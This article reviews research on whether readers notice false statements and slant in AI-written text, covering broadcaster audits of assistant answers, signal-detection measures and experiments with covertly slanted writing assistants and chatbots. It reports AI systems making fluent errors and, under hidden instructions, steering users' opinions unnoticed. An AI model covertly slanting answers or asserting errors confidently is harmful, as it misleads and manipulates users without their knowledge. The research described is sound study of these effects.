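# Do people notice bias and subtle errors in AI-written text?

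## What it means to notice an error or a slant, and how it is measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text. They run assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, which people use to answer questions, summarise documents, draft letters and finish sentences. Some of that text is wrong, and some of it favours one side of a disputed question. Experiments can test whether people notice, but the results depend a good deal on the kind of error or slant in the text and on what counts as noticing it.

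In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. According to one sentence of the answer, climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The research group behind the figures had recorded 219 events but had enough data to investigate only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. A reader of ChatGPT's sentence would instead conclude that climate change had intensified about one event in nine. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) classifies the case as an omission. Both numbers in the sentence are correct. A fact-checker could mark only the word "analysed" as wrong, and nothing in the sentence would prompt a reader to check it.

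That last point follows from how the programs work. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers then train it on people's judgements of its answers, and many assistants also search the web and cite pages. The grammar and tone are much the same whether or not the content is right.

### Kinds of fault

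The *Toolkit* grew out of a project by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters examined more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions, and Yezza and colleagues sorted the problems into 38 "failure modes". Five broader kinds are enough for discussing what readers notice. They overlap, but a reader has to do something different to notice each one.

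The simplest kind of error is a false statement. In May 2025 ChatGPT wrote that Francis was the current pope, although he had died and Leo XIV was pope. Most people who follow the news would catch that. Fewer would notice that Copilot was wrong to say NATO had 30 members, when it had 32. To catch such errors, a reader needs to know the fact or check a source, and the page ChatGPT cited about the pope had the right name. Some false statements are much subtler. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the article by the Spanish broadcaster RTVE had suggested that he lacked "preparation". A reader would have to compare the two texts to notice the difference.

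An overstated claim exaggerates something true. Perplexity presented surrogacy as banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor forbids it. ChatGPT reported seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", but that figure covered only the UK. A reader who roughly knows the facts may still miss such an error, because noticing it requires knowing the claim's limits, such as which country a number covers, how much a law settles, or how certain the claim is.

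Omissions are harder to notice because rereading the text does not reveal them. Copilot answered a question about Chinese exports using an article about a radio debate between two opposing views, but it reported only one of them. To notice the omission, a reader would have to know already that the other view existed. The same is true of the 29 investigated disasters.

Loaded framing, by contrast, is visible in the text itself. The BBC tested AI assistants in December 2024 and described an answer that credited Iran with "restraint" and called Israel's actions "aggressive". A reader who senses that other words would have fitted the events can spot this without knowing more about them. But the reader has to check the source to find out whose judgement the words express. ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the claim that Donald Trump set tariffs by "simplistic, even flawed" methods,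 but RTBF had used neither adjective.

An answer can also rely on one-sided sources. Gemini cited three sources on how long Vladimir Putin had been president, two from the Kremlin and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's evaluator pointed out that the answer did not mention that the length of his rule depended on two constitutional changes in his favour. To notice the slant, a reader would have to check the sources, recognise who was behind each one, and know what an independent source would have added.

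### Random error, systematic error and the problem of neutral

Suppose an assistant often misreports death tolls, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Any one reader may be badly misinformed, but over many answers the errors roughly cancel out. If the assistant always reports too few deaths, the errors add up and mislead everyone who asks in the same direction. This is systematic error, and it need not be political. A model learns from text that ends at some date, so its outdated answers lean towards the past, as in the examples of the late pope and the smaller NATO. A reader who sees one answer usually cannot tell a random error from a systematic one, because the pattern shows only across many answers.

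Slant is a consistent lean, in one text or across many, towards one side of a disputed question or towards one interest. To measure it, researchers must first say what a text without slant would look like. People disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the topic itself, whether it is tariffs or Viktor Orbán. A death toll, by contrast, has a correct number to check against, at least in principle.

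One way to measure slant is to take the cited source as the baseline. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists looked for words that implied a point of view or a value judgement and did not appear in the source. They found 141 significant cases in 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcasters' own material, about 6%. The method is practical because two people can compare the same two texts, but it misses any slant already in the source. It also still requires judgement. The Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because it considered "positive" a value judgement, though many readers would take the word as plain description.

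It is hard to say exactly how much such judgements vary. The share of answers with a significant fault of any kind ranged from 26% at one participating organisation to 67% at another. Some of that gap probably reflects real differences between languages and between the answers each group received, but the EBU and BBC also name inconsistent use of the rating scale as a likely cause, despite considerable effort to get everyone to use it the same way.

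Another baseline is equal treatment. Researchers send paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the side, group or framing they name, and compare the answers. If anything else differs, the cause of a difference in the answers is unclear. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT said he had, mainly against Canada and Mexico. When VRT asked Perplexity, it said the main target was the European Union. The answers may have been tailored to the asker's country, but the assistants and the requested sources also differed, so this pair cannot settle it. Equal treatment is also a poor standard where the evidence is unequal, and Yezza and colleagues list false balance as a separate fault.

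Researchers can also let readers set the baseline, for instance by treating a text as neutral when people from opposing camps both accept it. The baseline then depends on whom they recruit. I do not think any of these baselines is clearly best, or that one has to be. But a finding such as "60% of readers noticed the slant" is incomplete unless researchers state which baseline they used.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

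To tell whether readers noticed a slant, researchers also need to show a neutral text on the same subject to a comparable group. Suppose 65% of readers call the slanted text biased. If 40% call the neutral text biased as well, much of the 65% was general suspicion. If only 5% do, readers were responding to something in the slanted text.

The 65% is the hit rate, the share of people shown a faulty text who report a fault. The 40% or 5% is the false-alarm rate, the share of people shown a sound text who report one anyway. Signal-detection theory, a standard tool in psychology since the 1960s, combines the two. It assumes that every text gives a reader some amount of evidence of bias, with random variation from one occasion to the next, and that the reader says "biased" when the evidence passes a personal threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between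 the average evidence from slanted texts and the average from neutral ones, in units of the spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper that applies the theory to the decisions of language models, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(65%) is 0.385, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(5%) is −1.645. With 40% false alarms, d′ is 0.385 + 0.253, or about 0.64. With 5%, it is 0.385 + 1.645, or about 2.03. The threshold is given by c, and a positive value means that readers are reluctant to report a problem.

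| Call the slanted text biased | Call the neutral text biased | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 0 | −0.39 |
| 65% | 40% | 0.64 | −0.07 |
| 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |

A hit rate alone therefore doesn't show how well readers can tell slanted texts from neutral ones, because readers who can't tell them apart at all and readers who do it very well can both score 65%. The readers in the bottom row report fewer than a third of the slanted texts, yet they separate slanted from neutral far better than the group with 65% hits and 40% false alarms. False alarms matter most where faults are rare. If one text in ten is slanted and readers have a 65% hit rate, their "biased" verdicts are right about 15% of the time with 40% false alarms and about 59% of the time with 5% false alarms.

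The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence has the same spread for slanted and neutral texts. If each person judges only one text, d′ describes the group as if it were a single reader, so a moderate value could come from a few people who see the slant clearly and many who are guessing.

Research on news shows what goes wrong without the second rate. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants who had rated true news and news that fact-checkers had found false. Participants were more sceptical of news that went against their politics. They were not detectably better at telling true from false in it. A study that showed only false headlines would have credited them with a sharp eye for the other side's falsehoods, when they were doubting the other side's true stories too. (Overall, people in these studies told true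 from false rather well, but these were stories false enough for a fact-checker to rule on, a long way from 25 out of 219.)

Results from training studies can mislead in the same way. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, on a game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation, warns that an apparent benefit can come entirely from a change in how readily people call things false. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* includes a signal-detection analysis for this reason.

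### Ways to measure noticing

To calculate a hit rate, the share of faults that readers notice, researchers need to know where the faults are. The cleanest method is to insert known mistakes into some texts, leave others sound, and count who reports what. However, inserted mistakes may be easier to spot or odder than the ones a model makes unaided, and people who know they are looking for errors read more carefully than usual. If a participant complains about some other passage, researchers may count a false alarm even when the complaint is fair. The method also works better for factual errors than for slant, because people can dispute the experimenter's judgment of which texts are free of slant.

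The alternative is to have experts search real output, as the broadcasters did. They found a significant fault in 45% of answers from the free versions available in mid-2025. This often-quoted figure measures how often a journalist with a checklist finds a fault, not how often an ordinary reader would.

Many experiments instead ask a question afterwards, such as "Was the text biased?" This is easy to do and suits slant. But the question suggests that something was wrong, people may have forgotten what they thought while reading, and the answer depends on where each person sets the threshold. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) raises the threshold problem for perception experiments in which people say whether they saw a faint image. In signal-detection theory, people have more or less evidence and say "yes" when it passes a cut-off, so there is no inner state of "detected" or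 "undetected". A reader who answers "no" may have felt nothing, or may have felt a slight unease and not thought it worth a "yes". Asking the same question of people who read a neutral version helps to distinguish readers' ability to detect slant from their caution in reporting it.

Free comments avoid prompting the reader. If a reader writes, unasked, that the answer left out how many disasters had been studied, that is strong evidence that the reader noticed that specific omission. Silence is much weaker evidence that a reader noticed nothing, because people do not write down everything they notice, so comments tend to undercount. Someone also has to decide whether a vague remark, such as "a bit preachy", counts as noticing.

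Researchers can give people a draft to edit and see which faults remain. This has the advantage of measuring behaviour, but an edit doesn't always show whether the editor noticed a fault. An editor may cut a false sentence because the paragraph was too long, or notice a fault and leave it because checking would take an hour.

Recognising that a machine wrote a text is a separate skill from noticing errors or slant in it, and someone very good at the first may still not know whether the text is accurate. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people rate news fragments on two scales, one for human or machine authorship and one for fake or legitimate content. Ratings of authorship did not differ reliably between human and machine texts, though only about 2% of the fragments were human-written and the models were older. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the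 limits*, a Czech experiment by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), people picked the human text from a pair 55.4% of the time, and 65.1% with feedback after each try.

### Noticing, influence and correction

Noticing means that a reader, a reviewer or a program marks a text as wrong or slanted when it is. Influence is a change in what someone believes, writes or decides because of the text. Correction is a repair to the text or to a decision based on it. A reader can notice a slant and still be influenced by it, or avoid being influenced and still not correct it, although people often assume that noticing prevents influence and leads to correction.

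The weather sentence shows how noticing, correcting and being influenced can differ. One editor notices the problem when she looks up the source and finds the 29, but she does not correct it because the page has already gone to print. Another cuts the sentence for length without suspecting it. One reader suspects nothing and forgets the number by evening, so he neither noticed nor was influenced. Another thinks the figure looks odd but does not check it, and a week later still estimates that climate change made about a tenth of disasters worse.

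Asking that last reader whether the text influenced him would not help much, since he may not know. Researchers measure influence by comparing the beliefs or decisions of people who read the slanted text with those of similar people who read a neutral one or none. Experiments with opinionated writing assistants need both this comparison and a question about bias, because a user can report that the suggestions were balanced and still finish with a different opinion.

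## Why readers pass over false statements in fluent text

To catch a false statement, a reader has to know something that conflicts with it, recall that knowledge while reading, and then act on the doubt, usually by looking the fact up. Readers can fail at any of these steps. Someone who doesn't know how many countries belong to NATO has no reason to question "30 members". Someone who knows the number is 32 may still read past the error. Another reader may think 30 looks low but carry on because she is looking for other information. Researchers who only count reported errors can't distinguish between these three cases.

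People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, which probably explains many of the errors they miss. Psychologists have found it harder to explain why people miss errors about things they do know.

### Knowing the fact and missing the error

In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people said two. According to The Conversation, 80% of the participants missed the error, although they could later name Noah as the man who took the animals on the ark. The researchers had warned them that some questions would have something wrong with them, and had shown them an example. Psychologists call this effect the Moses illusion.

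The 80% comes from one very effective question. Across the four trick questions in Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people missed about 52% of the errors. When the researchers turned the questions into statements for people to judge, people missed about 27%. The change to statements may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also switched from a screen that showed each sentence for five seconds to a printed booklet. An assistant's answer consists of statements, but few readers stop to judge each one true or false, so it is hard to say which figure is closer to ordinary reading.

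In the best-supported explanation, as *The Moses illusion* describes it, people check a sentence in two steps. They first compare it roughly with what they remember, and they look closely only if the match is poor. In a question about Noah's ark, Moses passes the rough check because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice the error.

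If this explanation is right, errors in AI text will often be hard to notice. A language model predicts likely words, so when it gets a name or word wrong, the mistake will often be close in meaning to the right one. ChatGPT wrote "experience" where RTVE had "preparation", which is an error like putting Moses in place of Noah. AI text surely also contains errors like putting Nixon in place of Noah, but readers are much more likely to notice those.

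Psychologists use the term "knowledge neglect" for failing to use relevant knowledge that one has. Marsh and Umanath's chapter *Knowledge neglect* (2014) treats it as a failure to notice contradictions with stored knowledge. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which Duke University undergraduates missed the error in 41% of distorted questions, even though all of them could later give the correct fact.

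Readers can also miss a contradiction between two statements in the same text. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* describes an experiment in which people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many did not notice. When later asked to recall the paragraph, these readers often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the contradiction away. The proposed reason is that they relied too much on their overall picture of the text, or on their prior beliefs, and made the details fit.

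Ease of reading may make false statements more believable. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Brashier, Fazio and colleagues found the effect even for statements that participants knew to be false, such as a claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Their analysis suggests that people sometimes rely on fluency, the ease with which they take in a statement, even when they know the right answer. Fluency came from repetition in that research, and the experiment did not test whether clean grammar and a smooth style have the same effect. They may, and an assistant's false sentences would then gain as much credibility as its true ones.

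### Expecting the text to be true

A reader who knows enough to spot an error may still not be looking for one. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) proposed that people assume others are being honest and drop that assumption only in certain circumstances. Levine argues that this makes sense because most communication is honest, and that it lets people communicate efficiently, though they occasionally believe a lie. The idea goes back to a 1990 experiment by Levine and McCornack, in which even the participants they tried to make highly suspicious leaned towards believing what they heard.

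Levine's theory concerns lies, and a language model's wrong answer need not be a lie. Readers may still presume that a program is right if its answers usually are, for much the same reason. That presumption would be less reliable for news, given how often the broadcasters found significant faults.

Research on visual search also suggests that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. These studies ask people to find an object in a picture, so applying the result to reading is an inference. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, gave people a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Practice does not seem to remove the problem. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*,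 found that newly trained screeners miss rare targets too.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), twenty people searched for a tool among blurred pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The ten who could not take back an answer missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when one display in fifty did. Their false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. Calculated from these rates, sensitivity (d′) is about 3.7 in both cases, while the threshold (c) rises from 0.59 to 1.37. People could tell the displays apart about equally well in both cases, but were much more reluctant to report a tool when tools were rare. Each false-alarm rate rests on a handful of key presses, so the close match in sensitivity is partly luck. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) still describes the effect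 as fewer hits, fewer false alarms and a search that ends sooner.

The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer. After their corrections they missed 4% of the tools when tools were common and 10% when they were rare, a difference too small to be reliable with so few people. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but answered "no" too quickly, out of habit. If so, the effect may be weaker in reading, where people can go back over a sentence, although they do so only if something seemed wrong. Each display took less than three seconds, whereas radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and a study of them found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy.

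The closest evidence on text comes from *Memory and the Moses illusion*, which varied how many of the questions contained an error. Participants overlooked many errors but were better at catching them when they were more common. This gives some support to the idea that readers miss more errors when errors are rare, though the experiment used trick questions rather than long answers.

It would follow that as an assistant becomes more accurate, its readers catch a smaller share of its mistakes, though the total number they miss can still fall. At the 2005 miss rates, someone who checks 1,000 pictures misses 35 targets if there are 500 and 3 if there are 10.

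### Experiments with AI-written answers

The main experiments on how readers judge false AI answers used models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced. The models' error rates are therefore out of date, but the experiments' findings about readers may hold for longer.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people in the United States 18 answers each to general questions. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the answers. Six were accurate, six contained a minor hallucination (false content made up by a language model) and six contained a major one. For example, one accurate answer gave a colour as white. The minor version changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the major version changed it to neon green and added a secret that space agencies were supposedly guarding. About half the participants saw a warning with each answer that it might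 contain inaccurate information.

Participants rated each answer on a scale from 1, completely inaccurate, to 5, completely accurate. Without the warning, they gave a 1 or 2 to 25% of answers with minor hallucinations and 48% of those with major ones. With the warning, those figures rose to 32% and 57%. The warning did not significantly change the ratings of sound answers, so it seems to have helped people tell false answers from sound ones, not just made them more suspicious.

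Nahar and colleagues describe the results without the warning as near or below chance. They put chance at 40% because two of the five ratings counted as correct for a false answer. This comparison makes the participants look worse than they were, because someone rating at random would reject 40% of both the false and the sound answers. The participants gave sound answers an average rating of 3.99, minor hallucinations 3.21 and major ones 2.43, so they could tell the three apart to some extent. They were mostly reluctant to call an answer inaccurate, as truth-default theory would predict. Some may also have had doubts and chosen 3, "unsure", which counted as a miss.

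The experiment cannot distinguish people who did not know the answer from those who knew it but missed the error. Nahar and colleagues did not ask what participants knew, because the question would have put everyone on guard and weakened the effect of the warning. When asked afterwards why they had judged answers false, 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. Readers can notice all of these without knowing the fact in question, but a small, plausible error shows none of them.

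People also did not always act on their doubts. They clicked "like" on 52% of the minor hallucinations, compared with 71% of the sound answers. The warning lowered the accuracy ratings of false answers but had no significant effect on likes or shares. This matters if developers train models on likes and shares.

Readers who cannot judge an answer by its content may go by how reliable it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and this internal confidence is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Then 122 people read the models' answers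 and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

Steyvers and colleagues compared the models' internal confidence with readers' confidence using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers between 0.59 and 0.60. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, these scores correspond to a sensitivity of about 1 for the models and roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for the readers.

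In a further experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest had about 9 and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). Words such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved.

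That remedy depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested current models and found that, like people, they are overconfident on average.

Lack of knowledge explains the low scores in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments better than inattention or the rarity of errors does. Participants had to think about the chance of an error every time, and errors were common. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, because the researchers had chosen many on which the models were unsure. But participants mostly did not know the answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they could also give their own answer, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

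An assertive tone can hide errors even when readers are free to look things up. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer "how to" questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Paid crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors. Because the tone might also change how many errors the texts contained, the researchers themselves checked 300 texts for each type of error.

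| Instructed tone | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The percentages are the shares of texts in which crowdworkers and researchers each found a factual error. Crowdworkers reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in the cautious texts, but less than a tenth as often in the assertive ones. The researchers found errors in more of the assertive texts than the cautious ones, while crowdworkers found them in fewer.

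The columns on the right are especially informative because they cover details that the model had changed from the request. When the task was to summarise an article, the request included the article, so crowdworkers could find such errors by comparing the summary with it. They probably missed these errors at least partly for lack of time, since finding them required no outside knowledge. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of texts, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

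The exact gaps may be unreliable. If the researchers spread their 300 texts evenly over the five writing styles they tested, each style had about 60, so 24.6% is only about 15 texts. They also knew what they expected to find. And they took the most common of several crowdworkers' judgements, so the others could outvote a worker who had caught an error.

### How much subject knowledge helps

On texts written without a special tone, the researchers found factual errors almost five times as often as the crowdworkers did. This difference probably reflects care and time at least as much as knowledge of the subject, because the researchers had checked carefully but were not specialists in the products or news stories involved.

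Steyvers and colleagues compared people by how well they expected to do on similar questions without help. For GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half right had an AUC of 0.600 for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the rest had 0.579, which is not a reliable difference. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 29 percentage points in both groups. Self-rated knowledge made no difference for PaLM 2 either. This is weak evidence about real experts, because people who rate themselves highly may not know more, and the typical participant expected to get only 30% to 45% right, depending on the topic.

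The Duke study better shows how much knowledge helps, because the researchers checked that the students had it. These students caught 59% of the errors. Without the relevant facts, people would have caught hardly any except by guessing, so knowledge helped a lot but still left 41% unnoticed. The questions were designed so that people would miss the errors, and a specialist who reads slowly might do much better. But a specialist who reads quickly and expects the text to be right can miss an error for the same reason the students did, which helps explain why doctors and editors overlook mistakes in drafts on their own subjects.

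## Slanted writing suggestions and biased chatbots: how many users notice

Knowledge of a subject helps readers less against slant than against error, because every statement in a slanted text can be true. Readers have to notice that the text keeps favouring one side. To test whether they do, researchers have secretly instructed AI systems to take a side, let people write with them or talk to them, and then asked for their views on the topic and the system. Between 10% and 54% of users reported a slant, depending on the experiment and on whether they already agreed with the side the AI took. On average, users' opinions moved towards the side the researchers had chosen.

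### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a post on a mock-up of Reddit. The post asked whether social media is good for society. The researchers wanted a question of some political importance on which people did not yet have firm views. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 had an AI assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and 491 had one that suggested text against it.

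The assistant worked like the predictive text in an email program. About a second and a half after a writer paused, a suggested continuation began to appear in grey, letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, generated the suggestions.

The researchers produced the slant by inserting a hidden request, before the participant's text, to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, however, the model's continuations followed the participant, as one would expect of a program that predicts likely next words. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Independent raters then judged a sample of the suggestions. Of the complete sentences,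 86% took the intended side and 8% were balanced. The slant was milder when the model finished a sentence the participant had begun, with 62% of those suggestions taking the intended side and 19% arguing both ways.

Writers in the control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Writers with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences alone, wrote about 25% together with the assistant, and accepted 11.5% from the assistant unchanged. About one in four accepted no suggestions.

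Haste explains part of the effect. The scale for posts ran from −1 (every sentence against social media) to 1 (every sentence for it). The slant shifted the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38. It still clearly shifted the posts of those who took four to six minutes, by 0.20.

The assistants affected people's opinions less than their posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which psychologists usually consider small effects.

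Some of the same researchers then studied more contested subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided, a second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third wrote without an assistant after reading a fixed list of the model's arguments.

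In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, an essay began "In my view", and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Many people hold that view, and the sentence isn't odd, so a writer could only have noticed the slant by seeing that suggestion after suggestion leaned the same way.

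People who used the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, the researchers had asked for everyone's opinion weeks earlier, so they could also compare each person's views before and after. The control group's views had not changed. This is an improvement on the 2023 experiment, in which participants reported their earlier beliefs only afterwards, when the assistant had already slightly biased their recollections.

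Suggestions during writing had more effect than the fixed list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues take this as evidence that the suggestions influence people partly by leading them to put slanted views into their own writing. That is probably right, but the timing also differed, since people read the list once before they started and received suggestions throughout.

Dolan also reports a shift among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, which would mean that people can be influenced by text they decline to use. The evidence for this is a little weaker than for the main result, because these people chose to decline every suggestion and may have differed from the average member of the control group before they started writing.

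### What users thought of the suggestions

After the opinion survey, Jakesch and colleagues asked the people who had used an assistant how far they agreed that its suggestions "were reasonable and balanced". Of those whose own view matched the assistant's slant, 10% disagreed, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. More than half of the opposed group still agreed, and only 15% of them said the assistant was not knowledgeable or lacked expertise.

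These figures are hard to interpret because the question combined two judgments, whether the suggestions were sensible and whether they were balanced. Someone who found them sensible but one-sided had no good way to answer, and might well have agreed out of politeness because half of the statement was true. The five-point scale also had a middle option, and people who chose it were counted neither as noticing the slant nor as calling the suggestions balanced. The 10% and 30% therefore probably underestimate how many users had some sense that the assistant favored one side.

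The 10% could also overstate how many people noticed the bias. The control group had no assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have called a neutral one biased. General suspicion of writing assistants could explain all of the 10%.

In the 2026 experiments, according to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", so at most about a quarter reported a slant. This differs little from the 2023 result, even though the later topics included the death penalty.

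Jakesch and colleagues also asked users whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% of those who shared its slant said yes, compared with about 20% of those who did not. Users who already agreed with the assistant had less room to move toward its view, but they also accepted more of its suggestions, and getting another argument for your own view can fairly be called being "inspired". A yes to this question therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant swayed the user.

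Most users saw no slant and felt no influence, yet their opinions shifted on average. The people whose opinions shifted may not be the ones who denied any influence, so the averages don't quite establish that the assistant changed people's minds without their knowledge. In the 2023 survey, the favourable assistant raised the share who called social media good from 35% to 45%. Ten people in a hundred changing their answer would account for the whole difference, and many more than that acknowledged some influence on their argument. A majority of those who said "it didn't change me" could therefore have been right about their overall opinion, though they are less likely to have been right about what they wrote, where the effect was much larger.

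Few participants seem to have guessed what the researchers were after and obliged them, which is a common worry about such experiments. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions.

### Talking to a partisan chatbot

Chatbot users see more text in which they might notice bias than people who are shown a few suggested words at the end of a sentence. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned 95 people to a liberal version of GPT-3.5, 93 to a conservative version and 111 to a neutral one. Each person kept the same version throughout, and the researchers did not mention beforehand that a chatbot might be biased.

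In one task, participants gave their opinions on two policies that few people know much about, before and after discussing each with the chatbot. Liberals tend to support one of the policies and conservatives the other. The liberal policies were the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants, and zoning for buildings with several homes. The conservative ones were a foreign policy of acting without allies and "covenant marriage", which requires counselling beforehand and is harder to dissolve. In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide spare money between public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and settled on a final version. Participants sent at least three messages in each conversation.

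The researchers again slanted the chatbot by placing hidden text in front of every message. They instructed the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican" or a "radical left US Democrat", named the side to take and forbade words such as "Republican" and "conservative". They wanted a strong slant that wasn't obvious. They also tried "far right", but chose "radical" partly because it hid the slant better.

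In the budget task, both Democrats and Republicans shifted toward the chatbot's bias, even when it went against their usual politics. Democrats who used the conservative version cut schools' share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised schools' share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

The results on the obscure policies were more mixed. The conservative chatbot turned Republicans and Democrats against the policies that liberals usually favour. The liberal chatbot did not increase support for those policies more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one had already increased it in both parties.

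One conversation shows how this could happen without obvious pressure. A Republican asked the conservative chatbot to explain multifamily zoning, then said it sounded good for people who could not afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed but mentioned overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. When the user replied that it would depend on the location and the rent, the chatbot agreed again but returned to traffic and the character of the neighbourhood. The user thanked it for raising things they had not thought of, and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing. Opponents of such zoning do make all of these arguments.

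The researchers also had GPT-4 classify the persuasion techniques used in the budget conversations. The slanted chatbots' techniques did not differ reliably from the neutral one's, so a user watching for high-pressure tactics would have seen nothing unusual. The chatbots did differ in which aspects they emphasized. The conservative one, for instance, brought up security and safety more often.

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the AI models had been "biased in any way", with four possible answers from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Of the 188 people who used a slanted chatbot, 101 (54%) chose one of the two "yes" answers. The rate was the same for Democrats and Republicans.

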